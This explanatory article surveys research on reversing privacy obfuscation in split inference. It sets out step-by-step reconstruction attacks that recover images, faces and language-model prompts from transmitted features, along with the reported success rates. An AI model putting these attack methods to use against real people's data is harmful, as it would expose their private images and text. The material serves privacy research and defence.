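# Reversibility of feature obfuscation: when an attacker can undo privacy transforms of neural network inputs

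## What is feature obfuscation, and what counts as reversing it?

Feature obfuscation lets someone else's computer run a neural network on private data without receiving that data in readable form. For example, a phone app might recognise faces or check medical scans using a network too large to run on the phone. The phone runs the first few layers and sends the result, a list of numbers, to a server, which runs the remaining layers and returns an answer. This arrangement is called split inference or collaborative inference. Researchers call the numbers features or intermediate representations, and papers such as *From Split to Share* (2025) also use the term "smashed data".

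Split inference suits phones, which lack the memory, battery and processing power for a large network. Features can also be smaller than the raw input, and so faster to send (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019, *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference*). Another attraction is privacy, since the server never receives the face or scan itself. But He and colleagues found that an untrusted server could accurately recover the images from the features, in tests on small networks that classify handwritten digits and small colour photographs.

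An obfuscator is a further transform that the phone applies to the input or its features before release. In *Unsupervised Information Obfuscation for Split Inference of Neural Networks* (Samragh, Triastcyn and colleagues, 2021), the phone computes features z = M_c(x) from the input x, turns them into z' = g(z), and sends only z' to the server, which predicts from that. A good g removes information the task does not need and leaves the prediction nearly unchanged. The paper's example is a phone that unlocks by face recognition, whose owner doesn't want to reveal their mood or makeup. An obfuscator's utility is how well the task still works, usually measured as accuracy. Instance encoding is the general name for releasing a transformed version of each data item in place of the item. *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (Hwang, Li and Maeng, 2026)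 lists split inference, data obfuscation and "learnable encryption" among its variants.

Obfuscators fall into a handful of families, which designers often combine:

- Adversarial training pits the obfuscator against a simulated attacker and adjusts it until the attacker does badly while the task still works. Athanasiou, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TrustCLIP*, do this with an image generator that tries to redraw the original photograph.
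- Autoencoder-based obfuscators use a network with two halves, an encoder that compresses data to a short code (the latent representation) and a decoder that rebuilds the data from it, and train the pair to lose the private part on the way.
- Noise methods add random numbers to the features.
- Dropout sets a random share of the features to zero.
- Secret transforms scramble the features in a way that only the device knows. *Position Matters* (2026) covers one version, in which the device shuffles the order of the image patches.
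- Compression sends less. Samragh and colleagues, for instance, delete the components that the server's next layer would multiply by zero anyway, which costs no accuracy at all.

### What the attacker knows, sees and wants

Whether an obfuscator protects anyone depends on the attacker, and researchers have assumed very different ones. The attacker is usually the server, or someone who has broken into it. Most papers treat this attacker as "honest but curious", meaning that it runs its share of the network correctly but also tries to work out the input.

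Attackers differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the weights of the layers on the phone, which is plausible because, as He and colleagues note, companies commonly deploy published networks. A black-box attacker lacks the weights but can submit inputs and observe the resulting features. The attacker can then use these pairs to train an inverse network, which maps features back to inputs. He and colleagues also considered an attacker who cannot submit inputs and instead works from a shadow model, an imitation of the phone's layers that the attacker builds.

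An attacker's knowledge of the likely inputs before seeing any features, called the prior, matters as much as their knowledge of the network. *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on training data, distinguishes attackers with no data, attackers with data of a similar kind (for example, they know that the targets are faces) and attackers with data from the same distribution, such as pictures of the particular person. Even a simple prior helps. For example, neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so an attacker can rule out every candidate picture that looks like static.

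In *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023) assume an attacker who knows everything about the encoder except the random numbers it draws. This follows the long-standing security principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. An adaptive attacker knows which obfuscator is in use and designs the attack for it. Athanasiou and colleagues simulate one by retraining their image generator on the protected features. In *SIMBA*, Singh, Sharma and colleagues built a benchmark that tests several obfuscators against attackers with different background knowledge, so that the obfuscators can be compared under the same conditions.

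Reversibility also depends on how much the attacker sees. If a phone sends the same photograph 100 times, each time with fresh random noise, the attacker can average the 100 versions and shrink the noise to a tenth of its original size. Secret transforms have a related weakness. Maeng and colleagues warn that an attacker who has observed enough inputs together with their encodings can work out the secret. With text, it also matters how much of a single output the attacker has. A language model produces a separate list of features for every token (a word or piece of a word), and an attacker may have all of these lists or only the last.

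Finally, attackers have different goals. A reconstruction attack estimates the original input, such as a picture or the words of a text. In a re-identification attack, the attacker trains a classifier on obfuscated data to recover just one private attribute, such as gender, that the obfuscator was meant to hide. *Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for blurred pictures. Its reversal attack tries to restore a face well enough to recognise the person, whereas its discrimination attack only has to decide between a few known options, such as which of the ten digits is behind the blur. The narrower task is easier, and an attacker can succeed at it after failing at the broader one.

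### Three meanings of "reversible"

Encryption is designed to be reversible by whoever holds the key. Suppose that a phone adds a secret random number to each pixel, counting up to 255 and then starting again from 0. A pixel of 200 with the secret number 100 becomes 44. A receiver who knows the secret subtracts 100, wrapping around in the same way, and gets 200 back. To anyone else, 44 could have come from any value. The server in split inference has no such key and must compute on the numbers as they arrive, so it is both the intended user of the features and the feared attacker. Cryptographic methods can compute directly on encrypted data, but they are slow. In 2021 Samragh and colleagues reported that a state-of-the-art method took about half an hour and used 32 gigabytes of traffic for a single photograph, and in 2025 *From Split to Share* still ruled such methods out where users expect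 a quick response.

A transform can also be reversible in principle without a key. A transform is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output, so the output determines the input. Dividing a whole number by 1,000 is injective, but dividing it by 1,000 and rounding to two decimals is not, since 3 and 4 both become 0.00. Knowing that a transform is injective does not tell us how to find the input. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that for almost all settings of a standard language model's weights, two different prompts never give the same features at the last token. Those features therefore determine the entire prompt, but they left an efficient way of recovering the prompt from the last token's features alone to future work. Their algorithm needs the features at every position, and with those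 it recovered every token of 100 test prompts.

In the third sense, a transform is reversible if an attacker can in practice recover a useful likeness of the input, exact or not. In a blurred face, for example, each pixel is a weighted average of the pixels around it, so the face looks unrecognizable although most of the information remains, spread across neighboring pixels. Mahloujifar and colleagues approximately undid a blur by searching for an image that the same blurring software would turn into the released one. This worked even though the software rounds its results.

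A transform that permanently discards information can still fail to protect privacy. Pixelation replaces each block of pixels with its average. A block containing 10, 20, 30 and 40 becomes 25, and so does a block of four 25s, so no method can tell from the output which one was the original. Mahloujifar and colleagues found that coarse pixelation resists reversal, but their discrimination attack could still identify the digit in simple images of handwritten digits. The attacker knows what the ten digits look like and needs only enough evidence to choose among them. For the person in a picture, a transform is reversible in the sense that matters if an attacker can identify them, even without recovering the original pixels.

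### Attributes that leak without a reconstruction

Features can reveal a private attribute even when nobody can reconstruct the input from them. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) explains that features useful for a task will often contain evidence about a private attribute if that attribute is correlated with the task or with the inputs the task relies on.

Some obfuscators deliberately keep information about what a picture shows. Athanasiou and colleagues trained theirs to degrade photographs reconstructed from the features without hurting the task. The reconstructions lost fine details such as skin tone and face shape but kept the kinds of object in the picture and their rough layout. They scored about 2.5 times worse than before on perceptual similarity, while a classifier using the same features stayed within 0.5% of its former accuracy. If the private fact is the kind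 of thing in the picture, such as a wheelchair in the hall, this sort of obfuscator is not built to hide it. *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (2026) reports a similar result for embeddings, the lists of numbers that image-search systems compare. An attacker could infer what an image was about even after transforms that lose information, so making exact reconstruction harder does not remove the risk.

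Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, split language models between a client and a server, and designed a defence that perturbs the features in the directions that most damage a reconstruction. In one example, the prompt asked why some people enjoy being scared, by horror films or roller coasters, while others avoid it. At the defence's strongest setting, their attack returned gibberish, but the server's half of the model still wrote a sensible reply to the question that mentioned both horror films and roller coasters. Because the server generates the reply in this set-up, anyone running it can read the topic there, and no treatment of the features can hide what the answer has to contain.

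### Measuring a reconstruction

The commonest score for a rebuilt image is the mean squared error, or MSE: take the difference between each pixel and its copy, square it, and average over all the pixels. Zero means an identical copy, and lower means closer. Many papers report PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) instead, which is the same quantity on a logarithmic scale with the direction reversed. Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares brightness, contrast and structure. The formula in *PRECODE* (2021) amounts to a product of two fractions, the first comparing brightness and the second contrast and structure:

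$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{2mn+c}{m^2+n^2+c}\times\frac{2k+d}{v+w+d}$$

Here m and n are the average pixel values of the image and its copy, v and w are their variances, k is their covariance, and c and d are small constants that keep the fractions stable. Higher scores mean the copy is closer to the image, and an identical copy scores 1.

A made-up example shows how these scores can mislead. A thin white digit covers 5% of the pixels in a picture with a black background, where white is 1 and black is 0. An attacker who learns nothing and returns an all-black square gets an MSE of 0.05. Another attacker returns a perfectly legible digit on a dark grey background (0.25) and gets a worse MSE, 0.059. SSIM, computed over the whole picture at once, ranks the two correctly, with about 0.001 for the blank square and 0.33 for the legible copy. But a reader who saw only the 0.33 might well conclude that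 the digit was safe.

SSIM can also be misleading when images have black margins. Software usually computes it in small windows and averages the results. A window that is black in both images scores exactly 1, so an all-black guess gets a perfect score on the margins. *LightSplit* (2026) adds versions of its scores that exclude the black background for this kind of reason.

Real attacks can also produce legible reconstructions despite poor error scores. In *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026), an attack on handwritten digits never got its average error much below 0.62, on a scale where lower is closer, because it could only blend pictures the attacker already had. Most of six sample digits were wrong at an error of 0.85, but all six were right at 0.65.

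Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, compared the scores with human judgments. They attacked 14 image classifiers, asked five annotators whether each rebuilt image was recognisable, and ranked the classifiers by how much they leaked. The SSIM ranking agreed only weakly with the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.29, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The best of the standard scores reached 0.56. Their attacks rebuilt images from gradients, the signals that networks exchange in some kinds of shared training, rather than from features, but the step of comparing an image with its copy is the same.

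One remedy is to test directly for the private fact. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions (not the survey by Wen and colleagues), recommends reporting an image score together with a re-identification or attribute test, because a poor likeness can still reveal who someone is and a high SSIM may reflect only the background. *Conditional Imaging for Privacy-Preserving Visual Sensing* (2026) follows this pattern by running a face detector and then a face matcher on the reconstructed images.

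For text, the natural measure is the share of tokens recovered. Fan and Wang report precision, the proportion of tokens in the reconstruction that are correct, and recall, the proportion of the original's tokens that the attack found. Without any defence, both exceeded 98% in most of their tests. When they set 90% of the feature values to zero, precision on one small model fell to about 28% and recall to about 23%. Low scores like these can understate how much private information leaks. In their example at that level, the question about being scared came back as a jumble of fragments in several languages, but it still contained "scared", "watching" and "Roller coast". A high score can also overstate the leak. A reconstruction might get 19 of the 20 words in a patient's question and miss only the name of the disease.

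## Why can features that look scrambled still determine the input?

Data can look like nonsense to a person and still contain everything that was in the original. A person judges a transformed photograph by whether the face is recognisable, but a program can use any consistent relation between the original and the result, including ones no person would notice.

*Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov, 2016) showed that these two tests can give very different results. It attacked P3, a photo-sharing system that splits each picture into a secret part and a public part. The JPEG format describes every block of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 coefficients. P3 encrypts the coefficient for the block's average colour and all the large ones, and publishes the small ones. P3's designers ran standard face-recognition software on the public part, found that it failed,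 and concluded that the system protected privacy. But with 40 people to choose from, a neural network trained on the public parts named 97% of the faces correctly, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The small coefficients still varied from one face to the next, and the network learned those differences. Another network named 57% of faces that YouTube's own tool had blurred.

### A worked example with two pixels

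Suppose a picture has only two pixels, x = (0.8, 0.2), where 0 is black and 1 is white, and the device sends the server their sum and difference, (1.0, 0.6). Neither number is a pixel value, but the server can recover the picture exactly, because half the sum of these two numbers is 0.8 and half their difference is 0.2. Any linear layer whose weight matrix has an inverse can likewise be undone with a single matrix multiplication, even if it turns a photograph into what looks like static.

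If the device sends only the sum, every pair that adds up to 1.0 fits, including (1.0, 0.0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8). The attacker cannot calculate which pair produced the sum from the sum alone, and has to rely on a prior. Neighbouring pixels are usually alike, so the best guess is (0.5, 0.5). Each pixel is off by 0.3, which gives an MSE of 0.09.

The MSE of this guess is a quarter of the squared difference between the pixels. For a pair such as (0.52, 0.48) it is 0.0004. Guessing from the prior is therefore almost perfect in smooth areas like skin or sky, but inaccurate at edges, where the two pixels differ. An attacker with a richer prior, learned from thousands of examples of what edges in faces look like, can guess many edges too.

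Some transforms shrink a number instead of dropping it. If the device sends the sum and one hundredth of the difference, (1.0, 0.006), the server can multiply the second number by 100 and recover the picture, (0.8, 0.2). But if the device rounds to two decimals, 0.006 becomes 0.01, the server computes a difference of 1.0, and the reconstruction is (1.0, 0.0), with an MSE of 0.04. The unrounded transform is injective, but the attacker needs precise numbers to invert it.

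### What ordinary layers throw away

A ReLU, one of the most common operations in image networks, sets negative values to zero. If the picture is (0.2, 0.8), the sum and difference are (1.0, −0.6), and the ReLU turns them into (1.0, 0). The attacker learns that the second pixel is at least as bright as the first, but not by how much. If the layer also computes the reverse difference, the output is (1.0, 0, 0.6), and the attacker can solve for both pixels. *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer* (Xie, 2026) gives the general version of this method. A layer that outputs both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) loses no information, since subtracting the second from the first returns x, but it needs two outputs for every input.

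Pooling shrinks a picture by merging neighbouring values. Average pooling keeps the mean of each block and drops the differences, as in the two-pixel example. Max pooling keeps the largest value, so a block of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9 becomes 0.9, and the attacker knows only that the other three values are no larger.

A narrow layer, with fewer outputs than inputs, also has to map some different inputs to the same output. A 28 by 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit has 784 values. If a linear layer reduces them to 100, the image can change in at least 684 independent directions without changing the output.

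The first layers of an image network usually produce more numbers than they take in. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and a first layer with 64 filters at full resolution turns them into 65,536, or about 21 outputs for every input. The ReLU may set half of these to zero, but that still leaves far more than 3,072. According to *Deep ReLU networks* (2024), an attacker who knows the weights can recover the input whenever the layer has at least as many non-zero outputs as inputs, barring degenerate weights. This works because each non-zero output gives the attacker a linear equation in the unknown pixels. With random weights, about half the outputs are non-zero for any given picture, so three outputs per input would leave about 4,608 equations for the 3,072 unknowns.

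Injectivity requires more than this because it must hold for every possible input, including the one that switches off the most outputs. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) proved that large layers with random Gaussian weights are almost never injective if they have fewer than about 3.4 outputs per input. Xie has since shown that, as the layer grows, the probability that it is injective tends to zero below a sharp threshold and to one above it. Xie proved that this threshold lies between 4 and 7 outputs per input, and numerical calculations put it near 6.7. That figure is only a guide for real networks, because trained filters are not independent random numbers, but a first layer with 21 outputs per input is well above it.

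Adding layers can remove information the attacker needs but cannot restore it. If two images produce the same output at one layer, they produce the same output at every later layer, so a deep network is injective only if its first k layers are injective for every k.

### The data processing inequality

The data processing inequality states this one-way loss exactly. Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much one quantity tells us about another. Let S be a secret about the input X, such as the name of the person in a photograph. Let Z be the features and Z' the obfuscated features. If the device computes Z from X and Z' from Z, without using S in any other way, then

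$$I(S;X)\;\ge\;I(S;Z)\;\ge\;I(S;Z')$$

Each step can preserve or lose information about the secret but cannot add any. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) describes the same ordering for the successive layers of a network. The limit also applies to the attacker's reconstruction, because it is computed from Z'. If coarse pixelation has removed the shape of a nose, any nose in the reconstruction comes from the attacker's prior, so a sharp, convincing face may not match any real person.

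The inequality is much less reassuring for someone designing an obfuscator, because it allows equality, and every injective transform achieves it. Even a transform that loses information can keep the information that matters. Suppose a transform keeps the sum of two pixels and drops their difference. If the secret is which pixel is brighter, and either answer is equally likely whatever the sum, then the pair contains one bit about the secret and the sum contains none, so the transform hides it completely. If the secret is whether the pair is bright overall, the sum still contains all of it.

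The inequality also doesn't measure how hard information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted text, which determines the plain text for anyone with unlimited computing power. Decryption adds no mutual information but lets a person read the message. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) proves, for the setting it analyses, that with any finite number of training examples, some preprocessing step improves a classifier even though the step cannot add information. An attacker can therefore benefit from restoring a picture before trying to interpret it.

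### Blur against pixelation

Mahloujifar and colleagues measured this gain in a 2025 study of image obfuscation, using handwritten digits, house numbers from Google Street View and photographs of licence plates. They obfuscated each set with Gaussian blur, pixelation, and pixelation with random noise added to the averages. They then tested networks that read clear pictures on each obfuscated picture, before and after a reversal attack. On clear pictures, the networks read 98.8% of the handwritten digits and 94.5% of the house numbers.

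Mahloujifar and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker who knew the blurring software in detail. The software averages along the rows three times and along the columns three times, rounding the result after each pass. The attack starts from random noise and searches for a picture that blurs to the released one. Rounding would normally block this kind of search, because tiny changes to the candidate picture often leave the rounded value unchanged. They got around this by calculating each adjustment to the candidate as if rounding passed changes straight through.

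The discrimination attack trains a classifier directly on obfuscated pictures with their correct labels. There were too few labelled characters to try this on licence plates. In the table, "4×4" means that the whole picture is divided into 16 blocks and only the average of each is kept. All figures are percentages read correctly.

| Transform | Digits, before → after reversal | House numbers, before → after | Plate characters, before → after | Classifier trained on obfuscated digits | The same for house numbers |
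|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light blur | 47.8 → 79.8 | 56.8 → 84.2 | 35 → 88 | 97.6 | 84 |
| Heavy blur | 12.9 → 58.8 | 29.6 → 55.4 | 26 → 60 | 95.8 | 72 |
| Pixelation 4×4 | 23.5 → 23.4 | 25.9 → 25.9 | 24.6 → 24.6 | 83.5 | 55.1 |
| Pixelation 2×2 | 14.7 → 14.7 | 19.6 → 19.6 | 23 → 23 | 51.2 | 23.8 |
| Pixelation 1×1 | 5.6 → 5.6 | 19.6 → 19.6 | 22 → 22 | 22.1 | 19.6 |
| Noisy pixelation 4×4 | 28.3 → 23.8 | 21.1 → 25.9 | 24.5 → 24.5 | 80.9 | 49.2 |

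The plate reader got about 22% of characters right even when each plate was a single flat colour, so only scores well above 22% show a leak. Mahloujifar and colleagues suggest that the reader was using the fixed layout of the European plates it was trained on.

Blur is injective in exact arithmetic. Like the device that sent a hundredth of the difference, it shrinks fine detail without deleting it, but rounding then destroys some of that detail. A heavier blur shrinks the detail further, so rounding destroys more of it and the restored pictures are harder to read.

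The search can't single out the original of a pixelated picture because countless pictures match the released one exactly. The released picture is itself a match, since pixelating it again changes nothing. The trained classifiers, which had learned what pixelated digits look like, identified 83.5% of the handwritten ones from only 16 averages. McPherson and colleagues had already passed 80% in 2016 with a grid of the same size. Even one average for the whole picture gave 22%, about twice the rate of guessing, presumably because a 1 takes less ink than an 8. The noise made little difference, perhaps only because it was weak.

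Mahloujifar and colleagues used only digits and plates because recognising real people from obfuscated photographs would have raised ethical concerns. McPherson and colleagues did test faces. When they pixelated photographs of 530 celebrities into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, their network named 57% correctly, compared with 0.19% for random guessing.

### Why a language model's features determine the prompt

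Nikolaou and colleagues proved an injectivity theorem for language models, even though these models seem to lose information when they normalise values, average across positions, and compress prompts of different lengths into a list of fixed length for the last token. The proof relies on a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length, which allow only finitely many prompts.

If two pixels, x₁ and x₂, can each be only black (0) or white (1), a narrow layer with the single output ax₁ + bx₂ can still give a different output for each of the four possible pictures. With a = 0.37 and b = 0.81, the outputs are 0, 0.37, 0.81 and 1.18. Two pictures share an output only if a = 0, b = 0, a = b or a = −b. Each of these conditions is a line in the plane of possible weights, and a randomly drawn pair of weights falls on one of the lines with probability zero. If the pixels could take any shade of grey, most outputs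 would each come from infinitely many pictures.

The theorem applies this reasoning to a whole model. It covers decoder-only transformers, the standard design for chatbots, in which a token's features depend only on that token and the ones before it. The starting weights must come from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian. The model's activation functions must also be real-analytic, which means that near every point a power series reproduces them exactly. ReLU has a corner at zero and fails this test, but Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed 18 widely used models and found that all of them use functions that pass. They left transformers for images and music as an open problem. The proof has four steps:

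1. Take two different prompts and consider the squared distance between their last-token features as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like the lines in the plane.
2. Rule out "zero everywhere" by finding one choice of weights that separates the prompts. If they differ in the last token, weights that pass this token straight through will do. If they differ earlier, one part of the model can copy the first differing token to the end.
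3. Repeat this for every pair of prompts. There are finitely many pairs, so all the bad weights together still have no volume, and random starting weights avoid them with probability one.
4. Show that training preserves this. A gradient-descent step can stretch or bend the space of weights, but it cannot squash a region that has volume onto a set that has none. After any finite number of steps, the weights still avoid the bad set with probability one.

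"Almost surely" refers to the random draw of the weights. Someone who sets the weights by hand can make a model that gives different prompts the same features, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token at the model's input). *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the theorem to every layer and to other smooth training methods, but points out that it does not cover low-precision arithmetic or the clipping of weights or gradients, which real training can involve.

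The recovery algorithm, SIPIT, needs the model's weights up to the chosen layer and the features at every position. It recovers the prompt one token at a time, trying candidates after the tokens already found until one produces the matching features. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,255 tokens, this takes at most about 2.6 million trials, although there are about 10^102 possible prompts. SIPIT uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, it recovered a 20-token prompt in 28 seconds on average, compared with more than an hour when it tried candidates in random order. On versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, it recovered 50 ten-token prompts perfectly after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also studies gradient-based inversion of decoder-only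 models.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions by comparing the last-token features of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in each of six models. They found none. The smallest distance in the four models for which they tabulated distances was 0.001, a thousand times their threshold for a collision. They then took the ten prompts with the closest features, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without finding a collision. The closest pairs that they inspected in Llama and Mistral were pieces of computer code that differed only in blank lines at the end, so an attacker who confused them would lose almost no information.

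### Rounding, compression and noise

The theorem guarantees that two different prompts have different features, but it sets no minimum gap between them. Von Strauss proved that the features of a finite set of prompts stay distinct under any disturbance smaller than half the smallest gap. In the example with four pictures, the smallest gap is 0.37, so no disturbance below 0.185 can give two pictures the same feature. Rounding to whole numbers can change a value by more than that, and it turns 0, 0.37, 0.81 and 1.18 into 0, 0, 1 and 1.

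To see when this happens in a real model, von Strauss rounded the features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for prompts drawn from a pool of 100,000 texts. Rounding to 8 bits per number produced no collisions, while rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. Even when two prompts collide, the attacker has only those two candidates to consider, which may be enough to reveal the topic. If the weights are rounded instead, a model still computes its features at fine precision, and Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in that case.

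Once features are rounded, long prompts can't all have different features. The last-token features of Llama-3.1-8B are 4,096 numbers, which at 4 bits each can take 2^16,384 different values. Each token takes about 17 bits to specify, so there are more possible 966-token prompts than values, and some prompts must share the same features. At 16 bits per number, this happens from 3,863 tokens. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar argument to bound the number of different texts a transformer can produce. Nearly all possible prompts of these lengths are gibberish, however, so the counting doesn't show that any two sensible prompts share the same features.

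Compression alone need not give different prompts the same result either. If the device replaces the 4,096 numbers with 512 random mixtures of them, distinct prompts still give distinct results with probability one, for the same reason that one output could separate four pictures. However, projecting the features onto 512 random directions typically shrinks the distances between them to about 35% of their original size, so a rounding step that was harmless before may cause collisions.

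Random noise can exceed half the smallest gap and still fail to hide the prompt. Suppose the features of the right token and a wrong one are a distance of 1 apart, and the device adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of the 4,096 numbers. The noise has a length of about 6.4, nearly 13 times the tolerance of 0.5, so the guarantee no longer applies. But an attacker comparing the two tokens will choose the wrong one only if the noise in the direction from the right one to the wrong one exceeds 0.5. The noise in that direction also has a standard deviation of 0.1, so this happens about 3 times in 10 million.

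## How does an attacker rebuild an input from its features?

Even when the features determine the input, an attacker still has to find it, and there are two basic ways to do so. The attacker can adjust a candidate image until its features match the observed ones, or train a network to turn features back into images and apply it to the features the phone sends. Most attacks published since 2019 refine or combine these methods.

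### Searching for a matching input

The search requires the weights of the phone's layers. Let f stand for those layers and z for the observed features. He, Zhang and Lee, in *Attacking and Protecting Data Privacy in Edge-Cloud Collaborative Inference Systems*, the journal version of their 2019 paper, look for the image x that makes the sum of two terms as small as possible:

$$x^{*}=\arg\min_{x}\;\lVert f(x)-z\rVert^{2}+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(x)$$

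The first term is the squared distance between the candidate's features and the observed ones. The second is a penalty for unnatural images, the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$\mathrm{TV}(x)=\sum_{p}\sqrt{a_p^{2}+b_p^{2}}$$

For each pixel p, a is its difference from the pixel below and b its difference from the pixel to the right. Static has a high total variation and a clear sky has almost none. The number λ sets how much smoothness counts against matching the features. The attack then runs as follows:

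1. Start from a blank image.
2. Run it through the phone's layers and measure both terms.
3. Use the weights to calculate, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would reduce the sum.
4. Change all the pixels slightly in the right direction, and repeat thousands of times.

For the two-pixel picture (0.8, 0.2), if the device sends only the sum, the penalty leads the search to the same guess as before, (0.5, 0.5). If the device sends the sum and the difference, the features already fix the picture, and the penalty only makes the guess worse. With λ = 0.1 the search returns (0.775, 0.225), which has a softer edge than the original. An attacker should therefore use a larger λ when the features have lost more information. He and colleagues set λ to 0 for splits before the network's first fully connected layer (one in which every output depends on every input) and to 0.1 after it.

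The search has to start over for each input. In *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025), a search of 20,000 rounds on a modern image network took about seven minutes.

### Training an inverse network

An attacker who can submit images to the phone's layers does not need their weights. The attacker collects m images of the same kind as the targets, such as faces, submits each one and records its features. These pairs then serve to train an inverse network g, which should make as small an average error as possible:

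$$g^{*}=\arg\min_{g}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert g(f(x_i))-x_i\rVert^{2}$$

The inverse network can have a completely different design from the network it inverts. Once trained, it rebuilds each image in a single pass, with no λ to tune. It also learns a prior from its training data, so a network trained on thousands of faces learns what usually surrounds a nose.

Its weakness is that it produces blurry images. Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, explain that a network trained to minimise squared error learns to return roughly the average of all the images that share the observed features. Suppose that the device sends only the sum of two pixels, and that the training pictures with a sum of 1.0 are (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half. The network learns to output (0.5, 0.5), a flat grey, with an MSE of 0.25. An attacker who picks one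 of the two real pictures at random has an MSE of 0 or 1 with equal chance, which averages 0.5. The grey picture has half the error, even though it never occurs in the data.

### The 2019 attacks

He and colleagues tried both methods on LeNet-5, a small network that classifies handwritten digits. It has two blocks of convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters, followed by three fully connected layers. They split the network either after the first convolutional layer or after the second and its ReLU.

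Their third attacker has neither the weights of the phone's half of the network nor permission to submit images. It does have the server's half and a set of labelled digits, so it trains a shadow model to replace the phone's half, adjusting it until the two halves together label the digits correctly. It then runs the search on the shadow model. The table gives PSNR in decibels, followed by SSIM. Each extra 10 dB of PSNR means the MSE is ten times smaller.

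| Attacker | Method | Split after first convolutional layer | Split after second |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Search | 39.7, 1.00 | 15.1, 0.60 |
| Black-box | Inverse network | 40.7, 0.99 | 20.8, 0.80 |
| Query-free | Search on a shadow model | 17.9, 0.64 | 8.0, 0.38 |

At the later split, the black-box attacker did much better than the white-box attacker, who knew more about the network. This is probably because the black-box attacker's inverse network had learned what digits look like, while the white-box search had no prior. The search ran with λ = 0, which removes the prior, because both splits come before the fully connected layers.

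The shadow model can label digits correctly while computing somewhat different features from the phone's layers, and the search then matches the wrong target. He and colleagues counted an image as recognisable if its PSNR was above 10 or its SSIM above 0.3. The query-free result at the later split meets only one of these thresholds.

When they moved the split to the first fully connected layer, the query-free reconstructions became much worse, so they advised designers to keep at least one such layer on the phone. They based this advice on tests with the weakest of their three attackers, on a network that is tiny by today's standards. Later attacks have recovered recognisable images from the last layers of far larger networks.

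### Confining the search to realistic images

Total variation is a crude prior, because a smooth smear scores as well as a smooth face. Generative models offer a much better one. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, includes a generator G, which learns to turn a short list of random numbers, the code, into a realistic image. The attacker can search over codes c instead of pixels:

$$c^{*}=\arg\min_{c}\;\lVert f(G(c))-z\rVert^{2}+\lambda R(c)$$

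Here R penalises codes unlike those used to train the generator. The search now considers only inputs the generator can produce, which removes the static and smears, but it can't find the original if the generator can't produce it. GLASS, a 2023 attack, used this method with generators from the StyleGAN family.

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, loosened this restriction by also adjusting the numbers inside the generator. StyleGAN2 builds an image in blocks, with the early ones controlling its overall appearance and the late ones its details. Their attack has four steps:

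1. Draw many random codes and adjust them until the features of their images come close to the observed ones, to get a good starting point.
2. Convert the code into the generator's internal style settings, and adjust those in the same way.
3. Run the first block and adjust its output, together with the style settings, so that the image the remaining blocks draw from it matches the features better.
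4. Pass the adjusted output to the next block and repeat, until the last block produces the image.

Each adjustment has a limit on the total change it can make. A higher limit lets the search reach faces that the generator would never produce by itself, but if the limit is too high, the search produces images that don't look real. In tests on the latest split, removing the limit lowered the PSNR from 21.8 to 18.7, close to the 18.2 that the attack achieved without steps 3 and 4.

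Qiu and colleagues attacked ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, which they had trained to classify 64-by-64-pixel images of celebrities' faces by attractiveness. They trained the generator on photographs of other celebrities from the same dataset, CelebA. The table shows the PSNR at three successive split points.

| Attack | Early split | Middle split | Late split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with total variation | 24.1 | 21.3 | 14.1 |
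| Inverse network | 25.1 | 23.0 | 20.8 |
| GLASS | 29.3 | 25.5 | 20.3 |
| Qiu and colleagues' attack | 33.1 | 27.4 | 21.8 |
| The same, with a generator trained on a different face collection | 31.9 | 24.9 | 18.9 |
| The same, without the weights | 19.3 | 17.5 | 14.3 |

The new attack was best at every split, but its lead over the inverse network shrank from 8 decibels to 1. With a generator trained on a different collection of faces, it fell behind at the late split. Without the weights, it had to try changes blindly and keep those that helped, and it did worse than the inverse network at all three splits. So an attacker who can only submit images would do better to train an inverse network.

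Larger pictures were also harder to rebuild. On ResNet-152, a deeper classifier, with 224-by-224-pixel faces and the other collection's generator, the PSNR fell from 21.6 at the early split to 16.0 at the late one.

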